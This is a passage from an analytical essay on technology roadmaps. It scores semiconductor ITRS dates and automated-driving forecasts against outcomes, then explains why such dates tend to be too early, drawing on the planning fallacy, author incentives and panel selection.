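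The industry sped up before the roadmap's dates did, however. Companies introduced 250-nanometre chips a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap, as dates were reckoned at the time, and the planners adopted a two-year interval between chip generations only in the 1997 edition. Firms that followed the 1994 roadmap would have kept to the old three-year pace. In 1999 the planners called for a return to three years, but companies ignored them.

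The roadmap could still have contributed by giving companies a date to beat or by helping them organise research. SEMATECH's 1992 plan may have mattered more than the published table. Flamm suggests that when a large group of chip makers announced specific new targets, suppliers had a credible reason to expect the cycle to speed up, and that this expectation may have caused the acceleration. The mechanism is the same as in the two-firm game, but across an industry. Flamm also names competition from Korea and Taiwan as a likely cause, and says it may be impossible to tell how much the coordination contributed.

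Prices give a rough upper limit. Flamm reports these average yearly falls, adjusted for quality:

| Period | DRAM | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–1994 | 20% | 27% |
| Early 1990s to end of 1995 | 12% | 47% |
| End of 1995 to 1998 (DRAM) or 1999 (microprocessors) | 64% | 62% |

Flamm then calculates how much of the later decline a shorter cycle can explain. Each generation halves the area of a component, and better design cut the area in memory chips by roughly another 30%. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, the cost of a component falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of its previous value. That is a fall of 30% a year if a generation lasts three years, which matches the long-run average from 1974 to 1995, and 41% a year if it lasts two.

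DRAM prices in the late 1990s fell faster than their long-run average by 34 percentage points, and the shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle can explain 11 of those points. Even if the roadmap had caused the whole shift, it would account for only about a third of the extra fall. Flamm attributes much of the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand, fiercer competition and shorter product lives. DRAM prices had also dropped by 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, when there was no roadmap. Flamm links that drop partly to Japanese companies, which had improved their manufacturing through joint research projects with their government.

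### What would have happened without a roadmap

The years before 1992 are the nearest thing to a test of the roadmap's effect. Chip makers introduced a new generation about every three years without an official roadmap. Flamm interprets Moore's law in this period as a set of self-reinforcing expectations. Companies could read the next date off the trend line, so they already had a form of coordination, and the roadmap's effect is only what it added to that.

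Competition could also keep the industry on schedule. Around 1980, most American companies were late with 64-kilobit DRAM because they tried to include improvements meant for the next generation. Japanese companies upgraded their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Without foreign competitors, the whole generation would probably have arrived late.

If the three-year cycle would otherwise have continued, comparing the cycle before and after 1995 gives an upper limit on the time the roadmap saved. At the old pace, the industry would have needed nine years for the steps it took in six by the dates in use in 2001, or twelve years for those it took in ten by the 2009 edition's dates. The gain is therefore two or three years, and part of it was due to SEMATECH and foreign competition. The roadmap may have saved more if new generations were becoming so difficult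 that the cycle would otherwise have lengthened.

Kyu tried to measure the roadmaps' impact but found cause and effect difficult to demonstrate. No person or organisation was responsible for meeting the milestones, and companies and laboratories had to find their own research money. Kyu argues that leading experts would not have spent so much time on a pointless exercise, and notes that 73% of the contributors in 2005 came from industry. This shows that companies found the meetings worthwhile, but they may have gone to learn about technical problems, avoid duplicate research or influence the targets, and a roadmap can be useful in all these ways without changing when capabilities arrive.

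### Why coordination did not deliver everything

The planners published dates for EUV lithography, faster clocks and 450-millimetre wafers too, and those dates did not fulfil themselves. The game helps to explain why. If firms gain a when all of them invest, and a firm that invests alone loses b, investing pays when

p > b ÷ (a + b)

With a = 4 and b = 2, the threshold is 1/3. If the joint gain is only 1, the threshold rises to 2/3. If even a successful joint effort loses money, no amount of confidence is enough. Equipment makers, who would have borne most of the cost of 450-millimetre wafers, were close to that last case.

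The game also assumes that the technology works once everyone has invested. If it works by the date only with probability s, and firms lose 2 when it fails, investing is worthwhile only if p × s exceeds 1/3. If s is 0.3, a firm can expect a loss from investing even when it is certain the others will invest too. A published date can raise p, but it has little effect on s when the obstacle is a weak light source, and none when it is the heat from a faster clock.

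Funding a supplier can do more than publishing a date. In the game, if customers cover half of a supplier's possible loss, b falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, and agreed to put €1.38 billion into its research. EUV reached volume production about seven years later. The same agreement covered machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which never went into production because the larger wafers offered too small a gain, even after the customers had reduced the suppliers' risk.

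### The end of the ITRS

The ITRS ended when the industry had far fewer companies to coordinate. About 19 companies were developing leading-edge factories in 2001, according to the trade site SemiWiki, but by 2016 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries remained, and GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018. A supplier with three or four potential customers can ask each one what it will buy and when, and put the answer in a contract. A public roadmap then adds less, and companies with so few rivals have more reason to keep their plans secret.

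In 2015 the organisers had already replaced 17 working groups with seven teams, only one of which, More Moore, dealt mainly with continued shrinking, as Semiconductor Digest reports. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reports that the planners, in their last edition, expected transistors to stop getting smaller by 2021 because further shrinking would no longer be worth the cost. This was roughly right for gate length, but manufacturers have continued to fit circuits more closely together. The leading manufacturers also continued to invest in new generations. If published dates had great power over the industry, this forecast should have led them to cut that spending.

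Chip generations have continued to arrive without the ITRS, though more slowly and with smaller gains. This counts against the idea that the industry needed a common public timetable to advance. But it is weak evidence, because the number of companies fell and the physics became harder at about the same time as the ITRS ended. The ITRS also has a successor, the IEEE's IRDS, though it covers much more than chip manufacturing, including computer systems and autonomous machines.

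### Roadmaps that nobody has to follow

Companies kept up with the chip roadmap, although no contract required it, because a chip maker that fell a generation behind lost money and because suppliers and customers could watch one another prepare. A roadmap in another field may lack these pressures, even if equally good engineers work on it.

Suppose experts in two industries correctly judge that a technology has a 90% chance of working by a certain year if all the necessary firms invest. In the first industry, competition and a shared deadline make it 90% likely that they all invest, so the technology has an 81% chance of arriving on time. In the second, joint investment is only 30% likely, so the chance falls to 27%. A forecaster who took the first industry's success rate as a measure of expert foresight and applied it to the second would overestimate the second's chance by a factor of three.

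A reader can judge a roadmap's date by asking which firms would lose money if it were missed, and whether those firms control everything the milestone needs. Chip makers and their suppliers controlled most of what a smaller feature size required, whereas carmakers also depend on legislators and safety authorities, and a published date puts much less commercial pressure on them. Signed orders, factories under construction and the money that AI laboratories invest towards their own dated goals are better evidence that a date will be met than the number of organisations behind a roadmap. Such spending makes it more likely that firms will do their part, but it cannot guarantee that the technology will work.

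## Automated driving: what the roadmaps predicted and what happened

There was much less commercial pressure to meet the dates for automated driving than the chip makers' dates, and the driving dates were much less accurate. Private cars reached every milestone above level 2 late or have not reached it at all. But driverless taxis, which operate within a mapped area with nobody at the wheel, began carrying paying passengers in 2020, about ten years before the forecasters expected any such service.

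### Two sets of forecasts and their scores

The EPoSS roadmap of April 2015 has the clearest dates for Europe. Besides the level 4 dates of 2025 for motorways and 2030 for cities, Dokic and colleagues expected a level 3 "traffic jam chauffeur" to drive in slow motorway traffic from 2020, and a level 3 "highway chauffeur" to do the same at higher speeds from about 2022. They also described an evolutionary route to these goals, in which carmakers improve existing driver assistance step by step, and a revolutionary route, in which driverless vehicles come out of robotics. They expected level 4 driving in cities to come from the robotics route, and warned that this route might lead to full autonomy sooner than people had originally thought.

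In a 2014 Delphi survey for the United States, reported in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Underwood asked a panel of engineers and researchers, mostly from the car industry, when each type of system would reach the market. Twenty of them completed all three rounds. The least ambitious item was a slow shuttle for campuses and pedestrian zones. Next came level 3 and level 4 on freeways alone, followed by truck platoons, in which linked trucks follow each other closely to save fuel, with a driver still in each cab. "High automation" meant level 4 on freeways and some ordinary streets, and "full automation" meant a car that needs no driver on any trip.

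| Forecast | Milestone | Predicted | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip (years) | Relative slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dokic and colleagues | Level 3 in motorway traffic jams | 2020 | on sale in Germany in 2022 | 2 | 0.4 |
| | Level 3 at motorway speed | 2022 | up to 95 km/h in 2025, never 130 | 3, or at least 4 | 0.43, or at least 0.57 |
| | Level 4 on motorways | 2025 | not yet in private cars | at least 1 | at least 0.1 |
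| | Level 4 in cities | 2030 | driverless taxis in the US from 2020 | −10 | −0.67 |
| Underwood | Campus shuttles | 2016 | on sale by about 2016 | about 0 | about 0 |
| | Level 3 on freeways | 2018 | on sale in late 2023, for slow traffic | 5 | 1.25 |
| | Level 4 on freeways | 2019 | not yet in private cars | at least 7 | at least 1.4 |
| | Truck platoons | 2020 | trials and small-scale use | at least 6 | at least 1.0 |
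| | Level 4 on freeways and some streets | 2025 | taxis on streets in 2020, on freeways in 2025 | −5 or 0 | −0.45 or 0 |
| | Full automation | 2030 | taxis from 2020, but only in mapped areas | −10, or not yet due | −0.63, or none |

Only the campus shuttle forecast clearly passes Fye and colleagues' test, which allows an error of 30% of the lead time. The forecast for Level 4 on European motorways could still pass if the capability arrives by 2028. The panel also did well on functions that were almost ready. It expected cars that combine lane centring with automatic distance control in 2014 or 2015, and they were on sale in the United States by then.

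Two French companies, Navya and EasyMile, were selling automated shuttles by 2016. The shuttles usually had an attendant on board, but Underwood allowed for one, so the forecast counts as met. They did not come into wide use, and Navya went into receivership in 2023.

Underwood put the same questions to 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles in San Francisco. Their medians matched the panel's for truck platoons and for high and full automation, and were one or two years later for the earlier items. But the participants had seen the panel's results before they answered, so their agreement adds little support to the panel's forecasts.

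### Level 3 cars came late, and their makers are withdrawing them

In March 2021, Honda offered the first level 3 cars, which let the driver look away from the road. It leased 100 in Japan, and they could drive themselves in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz received approval for its system in December 2021, according to Carscoops, and introduced it in the S-Class and the electric EQS in 2022. Carmakers could hardly have met the 2020 date in Europe, because the international rules for such systems took effect only in January 2021. Those rules at first limited the systems to 60 km/h.

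Next, BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced an option for customers in Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the option went on sale in March 2024 for €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways. When that article appeared in February 2026, the BMW 7 Series and the two Mercedes models were the only cars with a level 3 option.

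The highway chauffeur is harder to score. ERTRAC defined it in 2015 as a system that drives at up to 130 km/h from motorway entrance to exit, uses all lanes and overtakes. Mercedes raised its system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h in 2025, which is useful for following a truck in the slow lane but well short of that definition. The function came three years late if 95 km/h is enough, and is at least four years late if it isn't.

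ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* reports that Mercedes launched its system in the United States in late 2023. It worked on certain freeways in California and Nevada at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Underwood had asked about a car that drives from the entrance to the exit of a freeway without help, so the five-year slip in the table understates the panel's error. On a strict reading, the panel's 2018 date is at least eight years too early, a relative slip of at least 2.0.

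Both German makers then gave up on the feature, at least for now. Mercedes removed it from the revised S-Class in late January 2026, according to Huang's *BMW retreats from L3 autonomy, betting instead on a smarter L2*. A month later the German press reported that BMW would drop its system from the 7 Series with the model's April facelift. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) explains that the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in only a few situations. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems regularly switched themselves off, and that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, had shelved its level 3 programme in 2025. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low for level 3 to be profitable, but that the company would return to it if that changed.

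Instead, the carmakers are improving level 2. Mercedes's newer system can steer on city streets as well as motorways, and Carscoops expects it to cost less than level 3, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Mercedes has also announced a level 4 S-Class with the chip maker Nvidia, but so far this is another target with a date rather than a product.

A slip measures only the year in which something first arrived, so the withdrawal changes none of the scores above. But the withdrawal matters a great deal to anyone who used the roadmap to plan for 2026. A motorway operator who believed the EPoSS dates would have expected level 3 cars to be an established product by now, with level 4 cars joining them. The closest match in the semiconductor record is the 450-millimetre wafer, which also failed for lack of customers willing to pay, although the carmakers brought their product to market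 before they found this out.

### How far the dates moved between editions

ERTRAC's roadmaps of 2015, 2019 and 2022 cover the same functions, but the meaning of their dates changed each time. The 2015 charts show "deployment paths". The *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) instead shows "development paths", whose dates mark when a function is "ready from a technology perspective". A function qualifies once a prototype has been demonstrated in real operating conditions, which may be years before anyone can buy a car with that function. A function could therefore keep its old year in the 2019 chart even though its launch had moved back.

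ERTRAC's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022) mostly replaces years with decades, setting out an agenda for 2030, an outlook to 2040 and a vision for 2050. The 2030 agenda includes both level 3 and level 4 driving on motorways, but the roadmap places a full industrial rollout with many buyers mainly in the 2030s.

ERTRAC's charts place functions along a time axis without giving each one an exact year. The EPoSS roadmap, which fed into ERTRAC's work, gives years for the same functions, so it can be the baseline for measuring drift. Drift is the number of years a predicted date moves for each year that passes.

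| Function | EPoSS, 2015 | ERTRAC, 2022 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 at motorway speed | 2022 | by 2030 | up to 1.1 |
| Level 4 on motorways | 2025 | by 2030 | up to 0.7 |
| Level 4 in cities | 2030 | by 2030, in restricted uses | about 0 |

These figures are upper limits, because "by 2030" allows for an earlier arrival. Even so, the highway chauffeur, which EPoSS had scheduled for 2022, was still a plan for the years ahead in February of that year. The date for automated driving in cities hardly changed. The 2022 roadmap says it is feasible within the decade on dedicated routes with little other traffic, but that coping with all urban traffic will take longer.

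The date for level 5 moved furthest. In 2015 an ERTRAC chart that ended in 2030 included fully automated trucks as a rough estimate. Four years later the working group wrote that the technology for narrow country roads without markings was "not yet foreseeable". By 2022 it expected that even in 2050 automated vehicles would have limits beyond which a human might have to drive. A level 5 vehicle has no such limits by definition, so the expected date had moved from about 2030 to some time after 2050. That is a drift of almost three years per year.

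### Japan and China

Japan's carmakers were cautious in the roadmap that their association, JAMA, released in November 2015. It envisages a wider introduction of automated functions up to 2020 and expanded use between 2020 and 2030, predictions so broad that almost any outcome would satisfy them. The government was more specific in the 2017 edition of its *Public-Private ITS Initiative/Roadmaps*, which set target years for level 3 and level 4 automation on motorways and for driverless transport in limited areas.

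In 2017, three Chinese ministries published a long-term plan for the car industry that set targets for the share of new cars with automated functions. A national strategy for intelligent vehicles followed in February 2020.

| Plan | Target | Due | Outcome | Slip (years) | Relative slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2017 | Level 3 in private cars on motorways | 2020 | 2021, 100 leased cars | 1 | 0.33 |
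| Japan, 2017 | Driverless transport in limited areas | 2020 | level 4 service in 2023 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Japan, 2017 | Level 4 in private cars on motorways | 2025 | not yet | at least 1 | at least 0.13 |
| China, 2017 | Level 2 or 3 in 25% of new cars | 2025 | about 2022 | −3 | −0.38 |
| China, 2020 | Level 3 in large-scale production | 2025 | not by the end of 2025 | at least 1 | at least 0.2 |
| China, 2020 | Level 4 in use in specific settings | 2025 | paid driverless taxis in 2022 | −3 | −0.6 |

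A very limited service can be enough to meet a target, as Japan's was in 2023. Small electric carts in the town of Eiheiji follow a guide wire along about two kilometres of a former railway line at roughly 12 km/h. The service does qualify as level 4, but it is almost no use for predicting when a car will be able to drive itself around Tokyo.

China met its level 2 and level 4 targets early but missed its level 3 target. By 2025 more than 60% of new passenger cars in China had level 2 systems. The government approved the first two level 3 models only in December 2025, for named stretches of road, at up to 50 km/h for one model and 80 km/h for the other. Designated companies had to operate the cars, so private buyers still could not use the feature. Level 3 has also done worse than levels 2 and 4 in Europe and America.

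China's 2017 plan also called for more than half of new cars to have at least driver assistance by 2020. China probably missed this target, since only about 15% of new cars had level 2 that year, but that depends on how many simpler level 1 systems count toward it. Outside expectations had been much higher. Dokic and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the Chinese government saw automated driving as "pure reality already in 2020".

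### Trucks

Platooning looked like the easiest business case in automated driving. A truck following close behind another meets less air resistance, and ERTRAC estimated the fuel savings at 10% to 15%. The task force proposed starting with two trucks, keeping a driver in the second for legal reasons, and setting up a system to match trucks from different owners travelling the same way. Underwood's panel agreed more closely about platooning than about most of the later items, with half of its answers falling between 2019 and 2022.

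The savings were smaller than the engineers had hoped. Daimler, one of the largest truck makers, gave up platooning in January 2019 after several years of tests in the United States. Other traffic kept breaking up its platoons, and the trucks burned extra fuel to close the gaps. Peloton, an American company founded to sell the technology, closed in 2021. In Europe, a publicly funded project ran from 2018 to 2021 and developed platoons of trucks from different makers. In 2022, ERTRAC listed level 4 truck platoons at up to 90 km/h in its agenda for 2030, and expected more advanced services, such as platoons in dedicated lanes or corridors, in the 2030s.

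Japan came closest to meeting its target date. The *Panel on Business Strategies for Automated Driving* of the economy ministry (METI) lists platooning among the projects it expected to realise between 2020 and 2030. In February 2021 three trucks drove in a line on a motorway near Hamamatsu with nobody at the wheel of the second and third. The government had wanted the technology ready by the end of March 2021, so the demonstration was on time. A regular commercial service was supposed to follow from 2022 but has not started.

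Meanwhile, a few companies skipped platooning and worked on single trucks without drivers. Aurora, an American developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A few weeks later, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer in the driver's seat, though the observer did not drive. By October 2025 its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a human driving, a distance that one long-haul truck can cover in a year. ERTRAC's 2019 roadmap had treated highly automated trucks on open roads as the "next challenge" after trucks on fixed routes between freight terminals, and Aurora's service is still closer to the fixed routes.

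### Driverless taxis

In 2015 Google tested a small car of its own design that had no pedals or steering wheel. Fortune (2015) reported that the company hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020. Waymo, the sister company that took over the project, met that target by opening a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

Growth was slow for several years and then fast. By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami. It had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and several smaller companies run taxis without drivers. Chinese companies have also started services in the Gulf states. Europe had only small services and trials at the start of 2026.

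Not every company got this far. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

Waymo's taxis do not quite fit Underwood's categories, because they have no one in the driver's seat but operate only within a restricted area. High automation covers a vehicle that can drive itself on some streets and highways within a restricted area, but has a person in the driver's seat who takes over elsewhere. Full automation covers a vehicle that drives without a human driver on highways and streets, in both town and country.

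The median predicted date for high automation was 2025. Driverless taxis reached that level five years early if driving on city streets is enough. If freeways must be included, they reached it on time, because Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Full automation was predicted for 2030. The taxis achieved it ten years early if it only requires that nobody drives, but if the car must also be able to go anywhere, full automation has not yet arrived.

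The case for scoring full automation as having arrived early is fairly strong, since Underwood gives the robotic taxi as the example of it. The study's summary also says that anything like an automated taxi is "at least 15 years" away, and it took about six. The middle half of the panel's answers ran from 2025 to 2035, so the actual date was earlier than even that wide range. On this reading, the panel's best answer was 2019, which was also one of its most extreme. Another panellist said full automation would never happen.

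### The wrong order

Nearly everyone expected automated driving to reach motorways before cities. The European Commission's *Roadmap on Highly Automated vehicles* (2016) recommended starting in safe and well-defined conditions, such as motorways with no crossroads, and described full removal of the driver as a longer-term goal for most vehicles. ERTRAC (2017) presented slides showing the same order, with a motorway autopilot first and urban roads later. This order was sensible because all traffic on a motorway carriageway moves in the same direction, and there are no pedestrians or junctions.

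In practice, the order was reversed. Driverless taxis have operated in cities since 2020, while private cars with level 4 driving on motorways are still not available. Waymo took another five years after its first driverless service to carry ordinary passengers on motorways. Mistakes are more dangerous at high speed, and a car that runs into trouble on a motorway cannot simply stop where it is.

The EPoSS roadmap dates four functions under its three milestones, which gives six pairs whose order can be checked. Three pairs are right: level 3 in traffic jams came before level 3 at higher speeds, and both came before level 4 on motorways. The three pairs that include level 4 in cities are all wrong. The experts understood the order of steps along their own industry's route but misjudged how fast the other route would go. Dokic and colleagues had warned of this in the text, but a reader who looked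 only at the milestones would have missed it.

It seems fairer to count the driverless taxis in Phoenix towards the EPoSS city milestone, at least for someone who wanted to know when the technology would work, because the roadmap predicted that this milestone would come from driverless vehicles and not from improved private cars. One could object that the EPoSS milestones are for Europe and mainly concern private cars. If the taxis are excluded for that reason, it is still open whether level 4 will arrive first on motorways or in cities, because private cars in Europe have it in neither.

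The next editions are hard to excuse. ERTRAC's 2022 roadmap appeared more than a year after driverless taxis had started in Phoenix, but it still named motorways as the most likely place for the first industrial solutions without driver responsibility, although it listed taxi-like services among the possible uses in cities. Perhaps the working group, led by people from two vehicle makers, a parts supplier and a motorway operator, thought mainly about products that its members would build or serve.

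### The dates for mass deployment

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues reviewed a broader set of American and worldwide predictions in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future* (2023). They screened more than 2,400 results from four databases and kept 67 original predictions from 43 publications, then added company predictions from press releases and newspapers. They concluded that no group, whether companies, governments or researchers, had met any of its dates for mass deployment.

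The review lists 36 company predictions, 25 of them due by the end of 2022. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 25 as unrealised in September 2022 and did not record the other two as met. Six of the misses were Tesla's, including a coast-to-coast drive without human help by 2017. BMW, Ford, Honda, Nissan and Volvo are also on the list. Some later deadlines have passed too. In 2016 Nissan expected to sell a driverless car by 2025, and in 2017 Honda expected to have level 4 cars ready for production by then, but neither company sells one.

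The list exaggerates the record a little. It counts BMW's goal of producing automated cars by 2021 twice, once for 2016 and once for 2017. The team also chose the company predictions without a systematic search, and says this may have introduced some bias. Bold promises get more press coverage than cautious ones, so the sample probably contains too many bold ones.

Companies were more optimistic than researchers. The median company prediction was 4.5 years for private automated cars and 3.5 years for taxi or delivery services, while researchers typically expected commercial availability in about six years. Both groups' dates were close enough to matter for budgets at the time and for the companies' investors.

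Google's predictions show that a forecast date can slip and still eventually prove right. In 2012 the company expected self-driving cars to be commercially available before 2017, and in 2015 it hoped for 2020. The date had slipped by about a year for each year that passed, which would normally suggest that the goal will stay out of reach. Yet Google met the 2020 date, though with a taxi service in one city rather than cars for sale. Its 2014 prediction that self-driving cars would be ubiquitous by 2019 was badly wrong.

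At least one company seems to have been too pessimistic. In 2022, Amazon-owned Zoox said that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. In September 2025, it opened a driverless service to the public in Las Vegas, initially free. Zoox may have meant deployment on a much larger scale, in which case it is too early to judge the prediction.

Most of these results depend on whether a forecast refers to first sale or mass deployment. Driverless taxi rides were first sold in 2020, earlier than the EPoSS roadmap and the Delphi panel predicted, but driverless taxis are still far from mass deployment. Most of the market forecasts in the review that give a share of vehicles put automated vehicles at about 10% to 25% of the fleet by 2030. The United States has roughly 290 million vehicles, so 10% would be about 29 million. To reach that number alone, Waymo would have to expand its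 late-2025 fleet more than 10,000-fold in about five years.

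## Why roadmap dates tend to be too early, and when they are too late

Most of the dates in the driving roadmaps were too early, and so were the chip planners' dates for faster clocks, EUV and larger wafers. Experts can make this mistake without being careless or dishonest, because a long plan can be too optimistic even when every part looks reasonable. They can also be too pessimistic, as forecasters of solar and wind costs were.

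### Plans in which every step succeeds

Suppose a carmaker's launch date depends on ten developments, such as a cheaper sensor, a backup braking system and a change in the law. Each has a 90% chance of being ready in time. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A plan can be likely to miss its date even when each of its steps is likely to finish on time. If a plan has ten independent steps, each needs about a 99% chance of finishing on time for the whole plan to have a 90% chance. A committee that collects a likely date for each step and adopts the latest one will therefore tend to publish a date that is too early.

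The steps in a real plan are rarely independent, though. If one cause, such as funding, determines whether all ten succeed, the plan's chance of success rises back towards 90%. Engineers may also have fallbacks. If every step has a second method with an independent 90% chance of working, each step fails only 1% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Chip makers had roughly this kind of fallback for shrinking features, since they could use water immersion and repeated exposures while EUV was late. The ten-step calculation is most relevant where every step is necessary and has no substitute.

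People are also too optimistic about single tasks. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final theses. The students estimated 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, which is 64% longer, and only 29.7% finished by their own date. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date.

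In a second experiment, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks that they planned to do within a week. Schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and jobs such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students had been 74% sure they would meet their dates for schoolwork, but they met 37% of them. Those who expected to take longer usually did, so the predictions were still informative.

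Deadlines had a much stronger effect than predictions. Among the 62 students whose schoolwork had an external deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. On average, they expected to take 5.9 days, took 11.0 and had 12.9 available. Roadmap dates resemble these deadlines if customers and competitors enforce them, and otherwise are more like the students' predictions. This may partly explain why chip makers kept to their dates better than carmakers did.

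Buehler and colleagues think people make this error because they imagine how the work will go and ignore how earlier work went. When they had students think aloud, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible problems. But students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than the others, so the recordings alone do not establish the cause. Another of their experiments provides better evidence, because the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction.

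Outsiders are usually less optimistic. Observers in the last of these experiments even expected other people's tasks to take longer than they actually took. But *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that traders on online prediction markets also overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Intentions explain only part of what people later do, so an outsider who treats a stated intention as a likely outcome will be too optimistic. An analyst who copies a carmaker's announced launch date into a market forecast makes the same mistake.

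Students' essays differ from industrial plans, but Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power-station equipment would take. For large projects, researchers disagree about how common the planning fallacy is. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies major construction projects, replies to a critic, Lavagnon Ika. The "hiding hand" is the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them, so a project can cost more than planned and still turn out well. Flyvbjerg finds the planning fallacy four times as often as the hiding hand, while Ika finds the reverse. Flyvbjerg objects that Ika's result would overturn several established fields of research, which is a reason to check Ika's data but does not prove them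 wrong. On either view, planners underestimate the difficulties at the start, and the two researchers disagree mainly about whether the projects were worth it in the end.

### Authors who gain from an early date

Promoters of large projects may also give early dates on purpose, to win approval. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, 2013) describes both this explanation and honest optimism. It is hard to tell from outside which one applies, because either can lead to the same published date.

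The 2015 ERTRAC roadmap gives some reason to suspect that appeals for funding make roadmap dates too early, since an early date makes such an appeal more urgent. It requests a total of €50–60 million in research funding. Its opening pages cite estimates that automated driving could have an economic impact of up to €71 billion in 2030, and warn that other regions might end up manufacturing what Europe had developed.

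The requests are evidence that the task force had a motive, but not that the motive changed the dates. In the same roadmap, the task force asks for a large cross-border trial of level 3 cars and treats proof of their reliability as an unsolved problem. A group that only wanted the technology to look close to market would have had reason to leave this out. Forecasters also seem able to be optimistic without asking for money. When Underwood asked the American panel whether the government should pay for pilot projects, only 24% said yes for low-speed traffic jam assistance, and the panel split ten to ten on level 3 driving in cities. Yet the panel expected level 4 on freeways in 2019, six years before the EPoSS date for European motorways. But most of its members worked in or around the car industry, so they may have had other reasons to be hopeful.

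Company predictions in the review by Agrawal and colleagues were more optimistic than researchers' predictions, as one would expect if a financial stake leads companies to predict earlier dates. Industry experts were more pessimistic than academics about nuclear power, according to the abstract of a study of three expert surveys that includes the figure *Elicitation results for large-scale Gen*. They expected nuclear costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected them to be 14% higher. The industry experts may have known more about building reactors, or they may have had an interest in making a case for subsidies. A reader who knows that an author has a stake therefore has reason to look for other evidence, but can't work out from the stake alone how many years to add.

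People with nothing to sell are optimistic too. In their second experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study was checking how accurate their predictions were, which should have discouraged them from giving an early date to make a good impression. These students were just as over-optimistic as the rest.

### How a panel comes to agree

People who think a technology will never work seldom volunteer to plan its introduction. Suppose 20 experts could join a panel. Fifteen of them each expect the technology in a different year from 2022 to 2036, and five think it will never come. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is between 2031 and 2032. If the five doubters stay away, the median falls to 2029 without anyone changing their mind.

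Underwood's panel began with 23 experts, and three left during the first round, citing their schedules. Over the three rounds, the number of "never" answers across all vehicle types fell from nine to one. (Underwood's report says in one passage that a panellist gave this last answer for full automation, and in another that nobody did.) Underwood interprets the fall as growing confidence that the technology would work and that the public and institutions would accept it. The panellists may have learned from one another, but they may also have given up an unusual opinion after seeing that few others shared it. Some of the "never" answers may also have come from the three who dropped out. The published totals don't show which happened.

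Panelists were sometimes right to abandon the answer "never", since driverless taxis did arrive. But close agreement among them did not reliably mean an accurate forecast. The middle half of their answers for level 3 automation on freeways spanned only two years, yet the first such cars reached the American market five years after the median date.

The people Underwood surveyed in San Francisco saw the panel's medians before giving their own dates, as did another 157 at a later meeting of car engineers in Detroit. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. In San Francisco the median for truck platoons was 2020, the same as the panel's, but a quarter of the answers were 2024 or later, whereas a quarter of the panel's were 2022 or later. Many people may have had doubts but stayed near the number they had seen, or they may have agreed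 with the panel about the middle of the range. Withholding the medians from half of the audience would have shown which explanation was right.

The choice of experts can also make a roadmap too cautious. The ITRS committee set its headline targets partly to counter its working groups' tendency to be conservative about their own fields. A specialist who works on the problems of one process every day may doubt that anyone will solve them by 2010, while a person may join a panel on automated cars out of enthusiasm for them.

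### From a demonstration to a product

A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles has a 95% chance of completing a 50-mile demonstration without one. The audience would think the car can drive itself, but an owner who covers 10,000 miles a year would see about ten such mistakes.

The remaining mistakes are hard to remove because many occur in situations that are each very rare, such as a mattress lying in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each turns up once in a million miles on average. A car then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. But after a million miles of testing, its engineers will have missed about 370 of the kinds (1,000 × e⁻¹), and after five million miles, about seven.

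Showing that a car is safe takes far more driving than that. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

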